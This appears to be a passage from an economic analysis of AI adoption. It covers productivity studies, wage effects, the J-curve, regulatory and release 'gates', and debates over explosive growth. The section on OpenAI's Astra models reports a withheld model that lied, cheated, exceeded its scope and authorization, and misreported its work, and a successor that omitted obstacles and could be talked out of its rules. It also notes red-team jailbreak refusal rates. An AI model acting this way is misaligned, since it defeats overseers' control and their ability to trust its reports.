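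The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level raised output by a factor of 1.46, which is about half of the raw increase on a log scale. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average effect at 14% and 18%, though the 18% estimate is not statistically significant.

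The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of bug fixes and new features rose faster than the total number of pull requests, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. On a log scale, pull requests rose by 70% as much as lines of code, compared with 24% for agents in the GitHub data. The difference may be because a company that decides what to build wastes less code than a crowd of volunteers, but the two studies also define their measures differently.

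The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by half. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviews in which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% of pull requests to 21%. Because volume grew, the number of such reviews still rose by about two thirds, but only by about a tenth per reviewer. Each reviewer therefore did only slightly more careful reviewing than before, and the company kept up with the volume by requiring less of it per pull request.

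It is unclear what the company lost by this. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss code that works but that nobody understands. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or from roughly $2 to $19 per pull request. He and colleagues have no figures on revenue or customers, so the effect of the additional pull requests on what the company sells is unknown. They consider their results an upper bound for the industry, because the company was unusually keen on AI and had many new projects. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by an estimated 12% in older ones, a result that could have been chance.

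### METR's trials and the missing tasks

The best-known result in the opposite direction also comes from work on older code. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI, usually Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them faster, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points.

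METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten from the original group. With AI, tasks took those ten developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and took the new recruits 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). These figures suggest AI had become more helpful, but both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the gain.

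Developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part in METR's trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts the time by 80% for three of them and by 5% for the other seven. AI saves 27.5% of the time overall, but if the developer holds back the three tasks where it helps most, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It also had trouble measuring time, because people worked on something else while their agents ran.

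Surveys become more tempting as trials get harder to run. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. By these estimates, 20% to 50% of the gain in speed became a gain in value. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needs one.

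Both answers may be too high. METR got replies from only about 2% of the people it emailed, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

### Workers' pay and company sales

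If AI makes workers more productive, employers may eventually raise their pay or change how many they employ. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for such effects in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in eleven occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including accounting, teaching and software development. Official records gave each worker's pay and hours up to December 2024. The researchers compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT came out. They found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%.

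This is only limited evidence about pass-through. An earlier version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) put the average time saving at 3%. Even if two thirds of that saving had reached workers' pay, pay would have risen by only 2%, which is at the edge of what the newer estimates exclude. In an interview, *Generative AI is not replacing jobs or hurting wages at all*, Humlum said that just 3% to 7% of the productivity gains reached workers as higher earnings. On a 3% time saving, that would raise pay by 0.1–0.2%, which the study could not have distinguished from zero.

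Some of the gain may also have gone to employers instead of into pay. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks, which could mean more or better work for the same wages. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check this because their data on firms' finances ended in 2022. They did find that employers who encouraged chatbot use had not changed their hiring or their total wage bill. These findings all predate the coding agents that the software studies cover.

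In the survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues, which ran from November 2025 to January 2026, 89% said AI had had no effect on sales per employee over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise sales per employee by 1.4% over the next three. Few executives could detect a gain of 1% or 2% among the ordinary ups and downs of a business, so "no effect" could easily mean a small one. A real gain can also fail to show up in sales per employee. If competition forces every firm to pass its savings on to customers, output rises, prices fall and sales stay the same.

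OpenAI's study of its business customers, published in August 2026, also found that AI use did not correlate with revenue per employee. This is weak evidence on its own, because revenue per employee differs enormously between, say, an oil trader and a cleaning company. But OpenAI had a strong incentive to publish a positive result if it had one.

### Discounting a headline estimate

Forecasts for the whole economy depend heavily on which stage is measured. Putting the 180% rise in commits into Hulten's formula, with software at 2% of GDP, gives a 2.1% rise in productivity. Using the 30% rise in releases gives a 0.5% rise, and using app downloads gives none.

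Anthropic has applied a discount of this kind to one of its own estimates. In 2025 it had Claude judge how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would take with and without AI, and estimated from the answers that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for a decade. That calculation assumed that Claude had succeeded at every task. The January 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index reduces each task's time saving according to how often Claude succeeds at it. This lowers the estimate to 1.2 points (67% of the original) for tasks like those in the chatbot and to 1.0 point (56%) for tasks like those that businesses send to Claude through their own software.

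The index then treats tasks as complements, since a teacher who plans lessons in half the time must still teach the same number of hours. This lowers the estimate further.

When AI fails at a task, the worker can spend longer on it than if they had done it by hand. Suppose a report takes an hour by hand and 12 minutes with AI, and the AI version is usable 70% of the time. A usable draft saves 48 minutes. If failures simply saved nothing, the average saving would be 34 minutes. But a worker who gets an unusable draft has spent 12 minutes and still has an hour's work to do, so the average is 30 minutes. If the worker also needs ten minutes to check each draft, it falls to 20 minutes, less than half of the original 48.

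Often someone other than the AI user checks the work. Scientific American reports that engineers are helping colleagues who have used AI to build incomplete software, and that low-quality AI submissions take up core developers' time on some open-source projects. A study that times only the person using the AI tool would miss this extra work and so overstate the time saved.

### The productivity J-curve

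Another explanation is that firms are spending the gain on things that nobody measures. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed this idea in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms have to retrain staff, redesign jobs and reorganise their data before a general-purpose technology such as the computer pays off. That work creates a lasting asset, but accountants and statisticians mostly record only its cost.

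Suppose a firm has 100 workers and makes 100 units a week. AI lets each worker produce 5% more, but ten workers stop producing and spend a year redesigning how the firm operates. The other 90 make 94.5 units, so measured productivity falls by 5.5%, even though the redesign is valuable. When it is finished and all 100 are back at work, output rises to 115 units. Productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, dipping and then climbing well above its starting point. The later figures make the technology look more productive than it is, because statisticians count the extra output but not the redesign, an asset that helps produce it. After correcting for such assets around computers and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson found that American productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures indicated.

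The standard historical example is electrification, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to every machine. Machines had to stand near the shaft, often on several floors. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and changed nothing else, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came after factories gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then build on one floor, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. Around 1900, nearly two decades after the first power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s.

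Many firms today have added a chatbot to an unchanged workflow, which seems to resemble the early years of electrification. Electrification shows that a large gain can follow a long delay, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. It is famous because it worked, and people rarely cite the technologies that firms spent years reorganising around without benefit.

### A delayed gain or an absent one

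The J-curve can be used to explain away any disappointing result, since the payoff can always be said to come later. The claim becomes testable once it specifies the size of the hidden investment. If AI raises productivity by g and measured output hasn't changed, the share of working time that goes into unmeasured investment must be g / (1 + g). With a 3% gain, this is about 1.2 hours of a 40-hour week, which is plausible. With the 46% gain that He and colleagues estimate, it is more than 12 hours a week per developer. A time-use survey could show whether developers spend anywhere near that much time on such investment.

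Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson infer the size of such assets from share prices, reasoning that investors will pay for good organisation even if it doesn't appear in a firm's accounts. This method is much less reliable during an AI boom, when a high share price may reflect only enthusiasm.

If firms need time to learn and reorganise, the gain from a given tool should also grow with experience. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the effect rose from a factor of 1.51 after three months of use to 1.99 after nine. However, the models improved during those months, and the researchers could not separate the effect of better models from that of experience. Demirer and colleagues have better evidence because they followed people who adopted a tool within three weeks of its release. For autocomplete, whose underlying model stayed the same throughout, the gain did not grow. For Claude Code,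 it fell at first, levelled off, and then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out. This suggests that better models, not learning, produced the later gains. Thirty weeks after adoption is too short a period to rule out a slower reorganisation. But if better models are the main cause, a firm that adopts late would lose little, because it would get the improvement at once. Under the J-curve, it would still have years of reorganising ahead.

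The J-curve also implies that firms that invest in reorganising should eventually outperform those that only buy subscriptions. Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers used chatbots more and reported larger benefits where employers encouraged use and provided both tools and training. In those workplaces, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day, but pay and employment had not changed after two years. This is some evidence against a quick benefit, though electrification took much longer than two years to show its effects, and the study could not observe output.

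Data that people already collect will soon allow better tests. If new apps fail only because users take time to discover them, apps from 2025 should catch up with older ones when Demirer and colleagues compare their use after a year or two instead of three months. The executives' forecast of 1.4% more sales per employee can be checked around the end of 2028. By then, researchers could also compare firms that redesigned their work in 2025 with similar firms that used the same AI tools and changed nothing else. They would need to measure output as well as revenue, because falling prices could hide a real gain.

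## Regulation and release decisions as gates

A firm can reorganise its work around an AI model only if it is allowed to keep using it. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 did not come back until 1 July, so for nineteen days firms could not use it, however well trained or enthusiastic their staff were.

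An obstacle like this is a gate. It can prevent all use of a system for a particular function, by a group of users or in a whole country, however much people want the system. Friction, such as a learning curve or an hour of paperwork, slows or reduces use, but people who want a system badly enough get past it.

The permeability coefficient α hides this difference because it is an average over many uses:

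α = Σ wᵢ · Gᵢ · fᵢ

Here wᵢ is use i's share of the system's potential effect, Gᵢ is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is shut, and fᵢ is the fraction of that effect left after friction. An α of 0.5 could mean that friction halves the effect of every use, or that half the uses face no friction and the law forbids the rest. Better training would raise α only in the first case.

### When one gate is nearly shut

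Suppose there are 1,000 hospitals and an AI system that reads scans. The developer offers it to 90% of them, regulators have approved it for 5%, 80% can get enough computing power, and 70% want it. Multiplying the four shares gives 2.5%, or 25 hospitals. Taking the smallest share gives 5%, or 50 hospitals.

| Change | Product of the four | Smallest of the four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 5% |
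| 90% of hospitals want it, up from 70% | 3.2% | 5% |
| Approval rises from 5% to 10% | 5.0% | 10% |
| Approval rises to 100% | 50% | 70% |
| Regulators withdraw approval | 0% | 0% |

Multiplying the four shares gives the right level of use if the conditions are unrelated, so that approved hospitals are no more interested or better funded than others. The smallest share is the right figure if every hospital that meets the rarest condition also meets the other three, for instance because regulators approve the system only for big teaching hospitals, which also have the money and the interest. Use can be zero even when every share is above zero, if none of the approved hospitals want the system.

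The two rules lead to different advice. A campaign to persuade doctors raises use by 29% under the product rule, so it may look worthwhile, but under the minimum rule it has no effect until approval widens. An analyst can't tell which rule applies from the four percentages alone, and also needs to know which hospitals each percentage counts.

### What developers withhold

Developers are the first to decide who can use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. Its successor, Mythos 5, also went to a limited group. When the June order ended, Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 for users worldwide, but to Mythos 5 only for US organisations that the government had approved.

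OpenAI divided a single model, Astra, by function. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the then-unreleased model. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. By the company's definition, Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards.

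The release began two days later, in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes access for a limited set of organisations first, then for paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version would review code and patch flaws but would not write a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that an attack works. A small group of testers got the advanced functions, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

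This gate does not stop every request. OpenAI reports that when testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If an attacker made ten attempts on Astra, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, there would be a 59% chance that at least one succeeded. The true figure should be lower, because repeated attempts are not independent and OpenAI has further filters and can restrict suspicious accounts. But a refusal rate that is excellent for slowing misuse can be poor for preventing it, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

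Limiting access also affects people it was not meant to stop. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded the limits would prevent some legitimate work on repairing vulnerabilities. The safeguards can even stop long-running tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were already meeting frequent refusals in August, when OpenAI offered vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. For unvetted programmers, the safeguards that block exploits also hinder other work.

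In late September OpenAI went further and withheld a whole model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and that it was supposed to be much better at working without human help. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said it withheld Astra because the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done.

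On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. By then it had also resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, with the models cut off from the internet. It is unclear how completely the new model fixed the problem. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), citing OpenAI's safety document, reports that GPT-6.2 more often fails to mention obstacles when describing its work, and that in early tests it was easier to persuade to break its rules than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals and is still investigating the omissions. Outsiders can't compare these results with GPT-6.1's, so they can't tell whether the model improved enough or the company accepted more risk.

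GPT-6.2 is also better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra. On recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, it ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5%. But Infobae reports that the new model is less useful to the public, even for permitted security work, because OpenAI tightened the default limits. In this field, a forecast that assumed usefulness rises in proportion to capability would have wrongly predicted an increase.

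Government tests can measure capabilities that a model's public release restricts. The British AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, although a setup error had given them more initial access than the testers intended. The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards. OpenAI told the press that access to cyber functions in the public version requires separate verification, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

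Some gates are invisible to users. Anthropic withdrew covert limits on Fable 5's capabilities after researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anyone who tests a model with hidden limits will mistake a release decision for a lack of ability, and will therefore underestimate capability and overestimate α.

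After closures, whole models have returned or been replaced within weeks, but limits on particular functions have lasted longer, and OpenAI tightened its own between September and November. Even a short closure can reduce use after it ends. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, a law firm's commentary on the Fable 5 shutdown, warns firms against letting anything critical depend on a single model. A firm that follows this advice will pay for a second system or keep staff who can do the job by hand, and either makes deep reorganisation around AI less profitable.

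### Price, chips and electricity

Price acts as a gate because a task is not worth giving to a model if it costs more than it saves. Suppose a model drafts a difficult insurance assessment, using 200,000 input tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) and 40,000 output tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, so the cost of the draft falls from $4.00 to $3.20. If the draft saves the insurer $3.50, the price cut makes it worth buying. The lighter GPT-6.2 Sol would produce it for 80 cents, though perhaps not as well.

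Because tasks differ in value, each price cut makes AI worth using for a few more of them, and total use rises gradually. The combined effect of thousands of these small gates therefore looks like friction. When cheaper models are also on sale, the price of the best model mostly determines which AI people use, and less often whether they use any.

Computing supply comes closer to being set entirely by its scarcest input. According to McKinsey, only TSMC of Taiwan could join Nvidia's H100 chips to their memory at the necessary scale in 2023, and buyers reportedly waited up to 11 months for a finished server. By October 2025 electricity had become the obstacle. Microsoft had AI chips it couldn't install because it lacked data-centre space with power. If a company has chips for 100 units of work and electricity for 60, it can do only 60, however many chips it adds. A new American power plant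 now typically takes about five years from its request for a grid connection to commercial operation, up from less than two in 2008.

Local opposition is another gate on the same path. It has delayed or blocked the projects counted by Data Center Watch, and New York State has frozen permits for large data centres. These actions stop construction in particular places, but people there can still use AI. An insurer in Buffalo, for example, can send its claims to a model running in Virginia. A New York freeze is therefore a gate for builders and, at most, friction for users everywhere, through higher prices or tighter usage limits. The effect on total supply depends on how many projects move elsewhere and how many are cancelled. Data Center Watch's headline count doesn't show this because it combines blocked and delayed projects.

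### The EU's timetable

The European Union's AI Act contains both gates and friction, which take effect on different dates. The 2026 amendment, known as the Omnibus, moved some of those dates.

| Date | What begins to apply | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Unchanged |
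| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | New |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 |

The bans are gates, but the high-risk duties are harder to classify. A system that prices life insurance is on the high-risk list, and from December 2027 its developer may sell it in the EU only after an assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. For most stand-alone systems, the developer carries out the assessment itself, so for an honest developer with a decent product the requirement will mean several months of paperwork rather than a gate.

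Postponement therefore removed some friction for sixteen months, along with the protection that friction was meant to provide. In Kim's model, the result is a higher social burden. Postponement may also affect when developers launch. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. A developer who expects the rules to be expensive has a reason to launch in November 2027 instead of January 2028, so a rule can speed up deployment before it applies.

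### Permits for driverless cars

California requires a series of permits before a company can carry paying passengers without a driver. Waymo got the state's first permit to test without a driver in October 2018 and won approval for a paid driverless service throughout San Francisco in August 2023, nearly five years later. It opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020 in Phoenix, Arizona, which had no comparable series of permits.

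The permits explain only part of the gap of almost three years between the two cities. San Francisco is a harder place to drive, and Waymo didn't start driverless rides there, even for its own employees, until March 2022. The permits delayed public service by at most about seventeen months, and by less if the technology wasn't ready for the public when those employee rides began.

The same regulators can also close a gate quickly. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and dragged her along the road. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, in part because it judged that the company had misrepresented what happened. Within days Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every other city, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year. Waymo kept its permits, so averaging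 the two companies would show a mild decline in driverless access to California's roads that neither company experienced.

### Rules that delay use and rules that raise it

Health care offers better evidence than AI does on whether regulation reduces a technology's use, because American states adopted different rules at different times. In *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker (2009) estimated that state laws restricting how hospitals could share patient information cut hospitals' adoption of electronic medical records by more than 24%. A system for exchanging records is less useful to a hospital that can't share them, and each hospital that doesn't adopt it gives other hospitals less reason to do so.

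Privacy rules had the opposite effect in some states. *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives*, by Idris Adjerid, Alessandro Acquisti and colleagues (2016), examined regional networks through which hospitals and doctors share records. Privacy laws alone tended to reduce the number of networks. But among states that offered incentives to build them, only those that also required patients' consent saw a net increase in working networks. Networks in those states also reported less concern about privacy, which fits the idea that the consent rule made people trust them.

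Clear rules can also shorten approval delays. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern found that the first medical device of a new kind took 34% longer, or about seven months, to get American approval than the next one. Technical novelty explained little of this difference. Approval times fell after the regulator published objective guidelines, so uncertainty about what companies had to prove caused much of the delay.

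For AI, the equivalent of those guidelines might be a law that specifies who pays when a machine-drafted assessment leads an insurer to wrongly refuse a claim. An insurer that doesn't know whether it would be liable may avoid using the system for refusals, even if no regulator requires it to. If a law made the insurer liable, its lawyers could price the risk and perhaps buy insurance against it. Whether such a law would increase use depends on how heavy the liability is, and evidence from medical records and devices can't settle that question.

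### Regulation responds to pressure

Forecasters can't treat rules and release decisions as fixed inputs, because people restrict AI systems when the capabilities or effects being forecast alarm them. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*, the June order seems to have arisen from a dispute over whether users could talk Fable 5 out of its safety rules. OpenAI's delays over the summer followed its own test results and an attack by its agents on another company. McKinsey warns that one large AI-enabled cyberattack could lead to rules that slow adoption far beyond the companies involved.

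A minimal version of this feedback lets α fall as pressure P rises. Suppose α = 1 − P, with P = αS as before, where S is the technology curve. Solving for pressure gives

P = S / (1 + S)

At S = 0.5, pressure is 0.33 and α is 0.67. Someone who measured α then and treated it as constant would forecast a pressure of 0.67 at S = 1. The model gives 0.50, because society has tightened the rules. It arbitrarily assumes that each unit of pressure lowers α by one unit, and restrictions won't relieve pressure that doesn't come from use. But any feedback of this kind makes a constant α too high for later years.

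Wider use of AI can also weaken regulation. Once firms depend on a system, they lobby to keep it, and governments that fear losing investment loosen the rules. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems while AI use was spreading.

Simple comparisons between places are unreliable because demand can prompt regulation. New York froze permits for large data centres because developers wanted to build them there, and a state where nobody wants to build has no need for a freeze. A researcher who compared states at one moment might find the strictest rules where demand was highest and wrongly conclude that strict rules attract data centres. Following the same states before and after a law changes avoids the crudest version of this mistake, but researchers still have to explain why the law changed when it did.

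### Whether incentives would defeat regulation

*Explosive growth from AI automation*, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, examines whether AI could cause explosive growth, meaning world output that rises by more than 30% a year. It argues that regulation probably can't hold back AI that can do most human work. Such AI could multiply output many times over, so a government that restricted it would give up enormous wealth and might lose military advantage to a rival that didn't restrict it. Keeping the restrictions would take cooperation among most of the world's governments, possibly for decades.

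Their third point is that enforcement will get harder. A government can watch very large training runs today because they need huge amounts of hardware, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates, from computer vision, that the requirement halves every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, a system that takes 10²⁷ calculations to train now would take between a hundredth and a thirteenth of that in five years, and a licence rule for runs above 10²⁷ would no longer cover it. Stopping every smaller run would eventually take surveillance on a scale that no government has attempted.

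Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. Their historical example is Britain, which tried to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and workers left illegally, until the government repealed the bans as futile. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which works imperfectly, than like the regulation of nuclear power. They concede that the hardware is currently easy to locate, that copyright law could cut off training data, and that a frightening failure could change what governments are willing to do.

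The argument about cheap training is convincing for limits on building AI but much less so for limits on using it. A hospital that uses an unapproved diagnostic system has an address, a licence and patients who can sue, so the rules can be enforced against it regardless of what the system cost to train. Smugglers could take a spinning machine to a country that welcomed it, but a hospital needs a licence in the place where it treats patients.

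Limits on use would have to cover a great deal of work to prevent explosive growth, though. Their paper gives a formula for output when AI does all but a fraction f of tasks almost for free and all other resources move to the remaining tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output is multiplied by 1/f². Growth of 30% a year for ten years multiplies output by about 14, so a law meant to keep a decade's growth below that level would have to reserve at least 27% of the economy's tasks for people. If tasks are harder to substitute for one another (an elasticity of 0.3), 16% would be enough. Reserving only the work done in courtrooms and hospital wards would fall well short of either figure.

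Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation may postpone AI's economic impact and deny only that it would hold growth to historical rates for several decades, so their argument does not rule out a delay over the next few years. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect diffusion to take decades, count laws and norms among the things that slow its last stage. The two pairs disagree about how long the delay will be, but on either view a forecast for 2030 could be badly wrong if it left the delay out.

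The events of 2026 partly support each side. The order against Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, and OpenAI was selling a replacement for its shelved model in under two months, as one would expect if the incentives to deploy are very strong. The limits on hacking functions stayed in place despite those incentives. Selling exploits to the general public would bring OpenAI modest revenue and a real chance of catastrophe, so its commercial interest mostly favors the restriction. Limits will be harder to maintain on a dangerous function that is also very valuable to its users.

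## Whether more capable AI spreads faster

When OpenAI's models became better at hacking, the company tightened its limits, and the public version became less useful for security work. When Anthropic released a better coding model, programmers got much more out of Claude Code. Permeability fell as capability rose in one case and climbed with it in the other. A constant α allows for neither, so the natural next step is to let α depend on capability, C:

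P = α(C) · C

P is AI's effect on society. If α changes by ε% whenever capability, C, rises by 1%, then the logarithm of P grows (1 + ε) times as fast as the logarithm of C. In the next table, C doubles every year and everything starts at 1.

| Year | Capability | Effect if α is fixed (ε = 0) | Effect if α rises (ε = 0.5) | Effect if α falls (ε = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
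| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 22.6 | 2.8 |

With the same AI, the effect after three years is eight times as large when α rises as when it falls. α can also change with time alone. In Chen's model, firms hand more tasks to AI each year whether or not it improves. People who expect fast diffusion make the stronger claim that better systems are adopted sooner.

Whether α rises or falls depends partly on the unit of capability. Suppose AI's effect doubles in a year when the best ECI score goes from 150 to 164 and the time horizon grows eightfold. In that year, α rises by 83% if capability is measured by the ECI, but falls by three quarters if it is measured by the time horizon. A safer measure is the lag between when a model can first do a task at an acceptable price and when half the firms with that task use AI for it. If the lag is shorter for tasks that became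 feasible in 2026 than for those that became feasible in 2023, AI is spreading faster.

The average α can also fall without use slowing down anywhere. Suppose AI can do 20 units of office work and firms hand over half of it, so α is 0.5. A better model can also do 20 units of medical work, but hospitals hand over only 5% of that. Total use rises from 10 units to 11, but the average α falls to 0.275 (11 of 40 units).

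### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades, partly because mistakes in some uses can injure people. They give the example of a tool from the medical-records company Epic that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis when outside researchers checked it on real patients. After cases like this, hospitals and regulators want evidence from actual use. A more capable model doesn't speed up the collection of that evidence, which depends on how quickly patients arrive. A hospital needs about 3,000 cases in a row without a serious error to be 95% confident that such errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, and about 30,000 to be equally confident that they occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000.

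That arithmetic slows the spread of AI only if regulators hold better systems to a higher standard. If the standard stays at what doctors achieve, a better system passes sooner, because it takes fewer cases to demonstrate a big advantage than a small one. Doctors can also consult a general chatbot without waiting for anyone to approve it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main premise is that organisations can change only as fast as the people in them. Staff have to learn new routines, managers have to redraw responsibilities, and sometimes legislators have to rewrite a law. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, also names organisational and political change as a possible limit on growth. But old firms don't have to reorganise if new ones replace them. A start-up insurer could build its claims department around AI from the first day. Replacement is quick where customers switch easily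 and anyone can enter the market, which is much more true of phone apps than of insurance.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but they still consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies within 10 to 15 years. They call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They recommend thinking about the size of the economy before its growth rate. An economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, and one that grows by 16.6% becomes ten times as large. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling within the same 15 years requires 6.1% a year for the remaining ten.

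Moll and Imas concede that economic growth can easily become explosive in a textbook model, because machines that replace workers remove labour as a bottleneck. They argue that five conditions must all hold for this to happen in practice.

The argument depends mostly on automation being fast and economy-wide, and the case for fast diffusion is largely an attempt to show that it will be. Automation may not need to cover the whole economy, though. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15% when AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, even without rapid progress in robots. This requires AI to reach that level by 2030.

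People must also keep spending heavily on whatever gets automated. If machine-made goods become very cheap, spending may shift to things that stay scarce, such as land or messy jobs that are hard to automate. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas gave the example of a "relational sector", where part of a product's value is that a human was involved. Such a sector would have to be enormous to hold growth down by itself. Under the formula that Erdil and Besiroglu use, if AI made all other work almost free within a decade, people would have to keep doing 62% of all tasks to hold average growth below 10% a year with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, or 51% with an elasticity of 0.3. A smaller human sector would be enough only if the rest of the economy took much longer to automate, so this condition also depends heavily on the speed of automation.

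Someone has to buy the output, and firms have to invest in producing it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes how demand could fall short. A firm that replaces workers keeps all the savings, but its former employees spend less with every firm. Suppose one of ten equal firms can save $1 million by automating, at a cost to the industry of $3 million in lost sales. Its own share of that loss is $300,000, so it automates. If all ten do the same, each saves $1 million and loses $3 million. A government could replace much of the lost spending through tax cuts or payments to households. The paper finds that such transfers would not necessarily stop firms from automating too much. However, excessive automation is not what would keep growth in single digits.

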